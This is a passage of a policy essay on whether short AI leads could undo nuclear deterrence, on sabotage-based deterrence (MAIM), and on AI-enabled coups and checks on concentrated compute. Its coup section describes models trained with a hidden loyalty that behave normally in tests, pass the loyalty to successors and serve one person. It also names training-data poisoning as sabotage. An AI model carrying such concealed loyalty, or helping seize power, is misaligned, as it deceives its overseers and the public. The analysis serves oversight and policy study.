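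AI might also make weapons easier to hide. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI could improve military deception and act as a "fog of war machine".

### Missile defence and command systems

Missile defence has to track and destroy perhaps hundreds of missiles flying at 20 times the speed of sound in less than 30 minutes. The attacker can add decoys, which are much cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

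Pimpale thinks AI could reverse this cost disadvantage. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, until AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and he forecasts only a tenfold one, which would make the two prices equal. That might still be enough for a leader with a much larger economy, since it could buy several interceptors for each of its rival's missiles.

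But a defence on that scale would take years to build, and everyone could see it. In the meantime, the rival could build more missiles or find ways around the interceptors. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. A country could also smuggle a nuclear device into an enemy's territory.

A cyberattack on command systems may be the most plausible use of AI against a nuclear force and is also the hardest for outsiders to assess. The American command network consists of more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground. An attacker might not have to disable all of this, because delaying the order to retaliate would give it more time to destroy submarines and launchers. Pimpale considers outright hacking of early-warning systems unlikely but thinks AI could find flaws that would delay or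 confuse them. Even a short delay could matter, since a missile fired on a low path from a nearby submarine can travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

The attacker could not test its software on the real network, because the victim might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack. Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch a retaliatory strike if its leaders had been killed.

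### How many warheads would survive

Suppose a rival has 1,000 warheads: 400 in separate silos, 200 on separate mobile launchers and 400 on four submarines carrying 100 each. The leader has a 95 percent chance of destroying each silo, launcher and submarine. On average, 50 warheads survive. The actual number depends mostly on whether a submarine escapes, as the table shows. In the last two columns, missile defences stop 80 or 95 percent of the surviving warheads.

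| Submarines that escape | Chance | Warheads that survive | Land if defences stop 80% | Land if defences stop 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | about 30 | 6 | 1 or 2 |
| One | 17% | about 130 | 26 | 6 or 7 |
| Two or more | 1% | 230 or more | 46 or more | 11 or more |

Even with the better defences, the chance that no warhead lands is only about 18 percent. Without missile defence, the leader would need a 99.98 percent chance of destroying each target to have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all.

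The example assumes that the strike on each target succeeds or fails independently, but real failures would probably happen together. A decoy that fooled the leader's AI at one site could fool it at every site. In the extreme case, the leader would have a 95 percent chance of destroying the whole arsenal and a 5 percent chance of facing all 1,000 warheads. The average number of surviving warheads would still be 50, but a government might judge this risk very differently. It would also have to rely on an estimate that nobody could test.

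Experts disagree about whether a nearly successful strike would be worth anything. Many academics think that once a rival can be sure of landing a few warheads, further reductions in its arsenal hardly matter. The United States has long targeted enemy nuclear forces anyway, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. The podcast's host, Luisa Rodriguez, also found it compelling that an attack with five weapons is extremely different from one with 300. A leader that could limit its losses this much could make more credible threats. But it would have to want something from its rival very badly to accept losing even five cities.

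A sudden advance could briefly help the attacker, because countermeasures take time. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic, but it never came close to being able to destroy them all at once. An AI breakthrough might be more dangerous if it consisted of software that analysed data the leader already had, because a rival would notice thousands of new satellites but might not learn that the leader could suddenly find its launchers.

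### Sabotage before the lead matures

A state that expects to lose its deterrent has reason to act first. LawAI, a research institute, argues that the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if artificial general intelligence leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and that if it disrupts deterrence, countries will take great risks to preserve their ability to retaliate, making everyone less safe. According to an essay published by the Council on Foreign Relations, the spread of nuclear weapons is most dangerous when a country is about to acquire them. The United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

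Rivals could corrupt the leader's training data, sabotage its training runs, cut off its supplies or bomb its data centres. Pimpale expects such measures to work only if rivals act early, because a leader that is far enough ahead will already have trained the AI it needs. The leader is an easy target at that stage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the largest data centres use too much hardware and give off too much heat to be easily put underground.

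Several countries could also act together against the leader. The best chips depend on ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, so a leader that alarmed its own partners could lose supplies it cannot quickly replace. Hendrycks and Khoja think even allies would be gravely concerned about fully automated AI research, because they would suffer too if the developer lost control of the result. Two nuclear-armed opponents would be harder to disarm than one. If a first strike had an 80 percent chance of disarming each, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 64 percent chance of disarming both. But coalition members would have to agree on when to act, and some might depend on the leader for chips or military protection.

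In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence based on sabotage, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each state would warn its rivals that it would disable any AI project that looked like a bid for dominance. The state would start with covert sabotage and, if that failed, escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and eventually threats against other targets. The states would negotiate which projects were unacceptable and allow inspections. They would also build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

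Hendrycks has said that a project in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help, for example, should trigger sabotage. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, argues that MAIM lacks features that make nuclear deterrence work, such as reliable retaliation and certainty about who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage needs neither, because its purpose is to stop a project before it succeeds.

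### Detection, timing and escalation

A state can count a rival's chips and data centres more easily than it can learn about new algorithms. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) cites DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior American officials even though the United States had watched Chinese AI closely for years. It also warns that a state might mistake a harmless cloud-computing project for a bid for dominance.

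False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose a state watches 21 large AI projects, one of which is a real bid for dominance. If its intelligence agencies have a 90 percent chance of recognising the real one and a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging each of the others, they will raise an average of one false alarm and 0.9 correct ones.

Inspections would help, but MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that the case for them is circular. States are supposed to gain access by threatening sabotage, yet without access they cannot tell when to carry out the threat. MIRI also expects automation to increase so gradually that no single step would clearly justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise threshold. The United States, for example, has never said exactly which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would provoke a nuclear response, and no country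 has tested the limit.

Critics also fear that automated research could produce a decisive lead within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. Even months might leave little time to act on clear evidence. In the earlier example of strongly accelerating research, with r equal to 2 and a first doubling that took two months, the efficiency of the leader's software rose only fourfold in the first three and a half months, then about another 250-fold in the next three. A rival would have little proof of a threat during the first period, and if it waited for proof, it would have only weeks to act.

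Even if sabotage came in time, it might only delay the leader. MIRI notes that developers can return to a saved version of a model after an attack. The Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only about 11 percent of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed progress on both sides but did not stop it.

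A delay could still help a follower, because a nine-month interruption to the leader's work would use up a nine-month lead. But the leader can sabotage the follower in return. If sabotage halved both sides' speed, the follower would need 18 months to cover the same nine months of progress.

The threat of an attack that would only delay a project may not deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that protecting a project against attack takes resources away from research. A state that protected its project while refusing inspections would also reveal its intentions.

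*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, a dangerously unstable situation.

 

Each side would also know that the other might strike first, which would give both a reason to hurry. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these dangers come from the race itself, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce them. That is a fair defence of MAIM as a policy, but it does not make sabotage a reliable way to stop a determined leader. MIRI would rather set the limit much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because other states can observe these more easily.

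### From a model to a fielded force

A new model gives a country no military advantage until its armed forces can use it. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that adopting AI methods now matters more than discovering them, because they spread within months. The US Defense Department has ordered its staff to integrate commercial models within 30 days of their public release. But a model that works well in a data centre is useless on a ship that has lost its connection, unless engineers can adapt it to the hardware on board. The US Army trains officers to do this work but promotes them less often than their peers.

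The lead in fielded forces can be very different from the lead in models:

lead in the field = lead in models + follower's fielding time − leader's fielding time

If the leader's models are seven months ahead and both sides take two years to field a model, the leader stays seven months ahead. If the follower takes only one year and the leader still takes two, the follower fields an equivalent model five months before the leader does. If the leader takes one year and the follower takes two, the leader's advantage grows to 19 months.

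Dotterrer thinks China may be faster at moving civilian technology into its armed forces because its government has built institutions to do this. He does not measure how long either country takes. His argument applies better to software than to the means of disarming a nuclear power, since a follower that copied an algorithm would still need thousands of satellites and the chips to process their data.

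Elbaum (2026) worries in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that rivals will copy a model before the American military has finished integrating it. He proposes placing military staff inside AI companies and paying them to give the military exclusive use of important models before release. He also warns that the Pentagon cannot test new models as fast as they arrive, and that an update may break something that worked before. Commanders might accept that risk in logistics, but they would have much more reason to wait before relying on a new model in a nuclear first strike, where a short lead would matter most.

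### What earlier military leads achieved

Two of Prussia's wars support Dotterrer's view that organisation can outweigh a technical lead. In 1866, Prussian soldiers had rifles that they could reload lying down, while most Austrian soldiers had to load theirs through the muzzle. Prussia won in seven weeks and annexed several German states, but it did not conquer Austria. In 1870, France had a better rifle than Prussia and lost anyway, partly because Prussia had better artillery and mobilised faster.

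The Spanish conquest of Mexico went much further, but the technological gap was far larger than a few years. The Spaniards also had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed much of the population.

Kokotajlo's claim that a 30-year lead would once have been enough to conquer the world doesn't account for supplies. A German army of 1939 sent back to 1910 might have overrun western Europe, but it would soon have needed more fuel and spare parts than the economies of 1910 could provide. An AI leader would have a similar weakness if its forces depended on foreign chips. A well-supplied army may also fail to control what it conquers. The United States failed to control Afghanistan even though the Taliban of 2001 relied largely on weapons from a war that had ended in 1989.

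The American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s is the closest precedent for a short lead in a decisive weapon. According to Winter-Levy, American leaders held back partly because they thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack. Pimpale thinks better technology could weaken that restraint. A first strike with Cold War weapons would have killed tens of millions of people, but very accurate missiles with small warheads might destroy the same targets and kill tens of thousands.

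Earlier conquests are a better guide to what an AI leader could do to countries without nuclear weapons than to what it could do to nuclear powers. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although some of the others have allies that might answer an invasion with a nuclear strike. A leader could therefore come to dominate much of the world while a few nuclear powers remained beyond its control. That would be an enormous advantage, but it would fall short of Bostrom's definition of a decisive one.

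## What unchecked holders of concentrated compute could do with a short lead

A faction trying to take over its own country does not have to defeat that country's nuclear missiles, because no government can credibly threaten to use them on its own capital. A country's main protection against its own leaders, generals and companies is other people's refusal to cooperate. A lead in AI far too short for world domination might overcome that protection, since a coup takes hours or days.

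A successful seizure of power could also stop the lead from eroding. The leading American company has rivals close behind it, but whoever controlled the US government could shut those rivals down or merge them into one project. The new rulers would then hold most of the world's AI compute. Foreign nuclear weapons would still limit what they could do abroad, but American ones would discourage anyone from intervening to overthrow them.

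*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a company at the frontier could buy up rare minerals or the best sites for power stations before others recognised their importance. A government could later undo these purchases, unless the company had also gained control of the government.

### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building anyway and voted to end martial law within three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it credited the vote partly to soldiers and police officers who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

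Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 report for Forethought that AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems fly the drones, monitor communications and do the work of officials, a leader needs the cooperation of far fewer people. An army of machines trained to obey the head of government would not stall as the soldiers in Seoul did.

Someone with enough control over a model's training could also give it a hidden loyalty. The model would behave normally in tests and everyday work but serve that person when an opportunity came. If ministries and the armed forces adopted it, that person would have help throughout the government without recruiting anyone. Models that train their successors could pass the loyalty on. A few models are already very widely used. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88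 percent of businesses' use of language models through APIs. A hidden loyalty could therefore affect many companies at once, as the paper warns a single fault could.

A small group might instead keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else had weaker models. Claude Mythos Preview gives some idea of how useful exclusive access could be. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's release. Anthropic's partners used their early access to repair such flaws, but a group planning a coup would have kept them secret.

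These methods depend on a compute lead to very different degrees. A head of government who automates the army hardly needs a lead, because nobody else in the country commands an army. The main limit is how much of the armed forces AI runs, which will change more slowly than the models do. A company's leaders start with no soldiers, so they would need either a large capability lead or secretly loyal AI systems that the government already uses.

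Automation could also make coups harder. Developers could train military AI to refuse unlawful orders, and plotters couldn't sway it with bribes or threats to family, as they can with soldiers. But that protection fails if the person giving the orders can also have the system retrained. The plotters would also have few people left to restrain the AI if it turned out to have aims of its own.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by the pseudonymous nonplus, estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. It rests largely on intuition, so the ranking of the routes to that outcome is more useful than the total. More than half of the risk involves heads of government. In the two most likely scenarios, an authoritarian state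 pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI, or an elected leader joins forces with a top AI company. Company leaders acting without a government account for only about 8 percent, mainly because their own government would probably notice the threat and could stop them.

In June 2026, the US government showed it could restrain a leading company when its directive led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and, ProPakistani reports, Claude Mythos 5.

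### How often the leading company changes

A company planning a coup would also have to act before its competitors caught up. Epoch AI found that 17 models in succession led the Epoch Capabilities Index between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that, and the longest lead since then in the data was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

However, the count tracks models rather than companies, and a new leading model often comes from the same company as the old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it, which kept OpenAI in front for 194 days in a row. By Epoch AI's listed scores, OpenAI also led from 10 June 2025 until the data end a year later, except for about three weeks when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead.

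A company can stay in first place for a year with only a small lead. Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even if it is well within the margin of error. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it was one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on the index, according to ProPakistani. After a later recalculation, GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead. At OpenAI's usual pace, one point is less than a month of progress, so a lead of that size would be of little use in a coup.

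The close scores therefore suggest more strongly than the turnover does that no company has had exclusive access to far more capable AI. But the index covers only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before its launch, nearly as long as the median model stays on top.

The companies may also not stay close. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other. She warns that the leading company could still gain unprecedented power, particularly if AI research accelerates sharply. In the earlier example with strongly accelerating research, efficiency rose a thousandfold in seven months.

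### When the rivals are not independent

Competition protects a country less well against its own head of government. Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, so one government has authority over all the leading companies. A president who wanted to use AI in a coup might need only one of them to cooperate. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of agreeing, the president's chance of finding a partner would rise from 10 percent with one company to 41 percent with five. The other companies could warn the public or help the courts, but the government might order them to stay silent or hand over their chips.

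Nearly all the rivals also depend on chips from TSMC, and several rent computing power from the same few cloud companies. One of these suppliers would struggle to stage a coup by itself, but it could withhold chips from one AI company and favour another, or help a government punish a company that resisted.

Collusion among the AI companies seems less likely, because any of them could expose the plan and none could be sure that the others would share power afterwards. It would be easier with fewer companies. The companies also have good reasons to cooperate on other matters, such as stopping distillation or agreeing to slow down. If they did slow down together, a company that secretly continued could build up a lead while its rivals held back, so someone would have to verify that each company had really slowed.

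### Few holders or many

Governments could respond to these dangers either by limiting how many actors hold large stocks of chips or by spreading the chips among more actors. A small number of holders is easier to watch, but each has fewer rivals able to resist it.

Suppose, for illustration, that every holder has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster through misuse, such as an engineered epidemic, and a separate 1 percent chance of trying to seize power. Nobody can stop misuse in time, but each of the other holders has an independent 50 percent chance of stopping an attempted seizure.

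| Number of holders | Yearly chance of disaster from misuse | Yearly chance of a successful seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 1% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 63% | almost 0 |

A second holder does not reduce the risk of a seizure, because it adds another possible plotter as well as another possible defender. Going from four holders to one cuts the risk from misuse by about three percentage points but adds half a point to the risk of a seizure. With these numbers, going to one holder makes things worse only if a seizure is at least six times as bad as a disaster from misuse, which is possible because a seizure could be permanent. The benefit of having more holders also disappears if they all answer to the government that is seizing power.

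*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes roughly this kind of change. A US-led partnership of allied governments and companies would get the most advanced chips first, perhaps eventually all of them, and would conduct most of the largest training runs. By the paper's own estimate, this would reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. It also notes that if costs keep rising, only a tiny number of organisations will be able to afford frontier training anyway.

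In *How to stop the AI apocalypse*, the economist Kaushik Basu draws the opposite lesson from nuclear weapons. The United States, the only country to use atomic bombs in war, did so while it had a monopoly, and restraint came after other countries acquired them. But a single case from the end of a world war is weak evidence, and it supports having a few holders, like today's nine nuclear states, rather than thousands.

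The better policy also depends on whether leads erode or become entrenched.

| Policy | Misuse | Oversight | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few holders, leads erode | Dangerous abilities reach outsiders later | Easy at first, harder as others catch up | Fades unless someone uses it quickly |
| Many holders, leads erode | Dangerous abilities reach outsiders sooner | Has to cover many organisations from the start | Low, except for governments |
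| Few holders, leads become entrenched | Mostly up to the holders and their customers | Few to inspect, but inspectors fall behind | High and possibly permanent |
| Many holders, leads become entrenched | Many possible sources | Hard, and harder as abilities grow | Lower only if the holders stay roughly equal |

If leads erode, limiting chips to a few holders mainly delays the spread of dangerous AI. Regulators could use the delay to prepare for that spread, and the concentration would be temporary as long as nobody staged a coup in the meantime.

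If leads become entrenched, a restriction meant to last a few years could permanently decide who holds power. Oversight would also become harder, even with only one company to inspect. Cotra argues that auditors will increasingly need AI to keep up with other AI, so an inspector with an older model might miss what the newest one did. Governments would have to spread chips early and roughly evenly, because a small initial advantage would grow.

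A lead could erode for some abilities and become entrenched for others. Fogelson and colleagues expect abilities with a natural ceiling to spread widely and those without one to stay with a few wealthy actors, and they note that the two kinds might call for opposite policies. Helping someone make a pathogen may require only a certain level of skill, whereas more skill always helps in outmanoeuvring a government.

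A government could therefore give more groups access to the best models without giving them the chips or weights. Legislators, courts, opposition parties and auditors could use the models through the developer's servers, with safeguards against misuse still in place. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing access among independent groups. But the developer could cut these users off or secretly give them a worse model. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) suggests building public AI infrastructure so that governments and citizens do not depend entirely on companies.

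### What would check the holders

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not show that a catastrophe will follow, and that anyone predicting one has to explain why the available corrections would fail. For AI-enabled coups, the explanation is that a small group could act without anyone else's consent or knowledge. The most useful checks would make the group depend on other people's consent again or ensure that others know what it is doing.

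If control were divided, those who hold the compute would again need other people's consent. People from separate institutions would have to approve any retraining of military AI and any large internal project that used the best models. Governments could also buy from several developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one developer's models would not affect every system. Between states, chips might enforce limits on their own use. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines using such chips to stop any state from getting too far ahead, but acknowledges that algorithms would keep improving and that a state with more compute could use AI to improve them faster.

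Outside auditors would need to examine training data, weights and records of who changed what to find a hidden loyalty. Testing the finished model might not be enough, since the loyalty would be designed to stay hidden during tests. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes oversight bodies with the power to demand evidence, and expiry dates on any decision-making authority that people give to AI.

Companies would find it harder to build a secret lead if they had to report how good their unreleased models were, how many copies they were running and what those copies were doing. METR's 11-week assessment at Anthropic was a step in this direction, but Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative.

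By late 2026, US federal policy relied mainly on voluntary commitments. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a one-page document. The companies promised internal controls, teams to verify them, outside auditors and review by an independent committee of the board. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

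At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and said they aimed to hold the first board reviews by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The promised controls cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, as well as models that unexpectedly gain access to systems, so a model that faithfully helped its company's chief executive seize power might pass all of them.

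A 2025 California law went further on disclosure by requiring large developers to give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But the law defines catastrophic risk mainly by mass casualties and large financial losses, so a developer could comply without assessing whether its leaders might misuse their access.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has stronger powers. Baker Botts expects the FTC's investigation of several leading AI companies to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, which would leave fewer holders of concentrated compute. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the group President Trump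 set up to coordinate federal AI policy. Although the FTC may be able to restrain a company, it is poorly placed to restrain a president who has a company's help.
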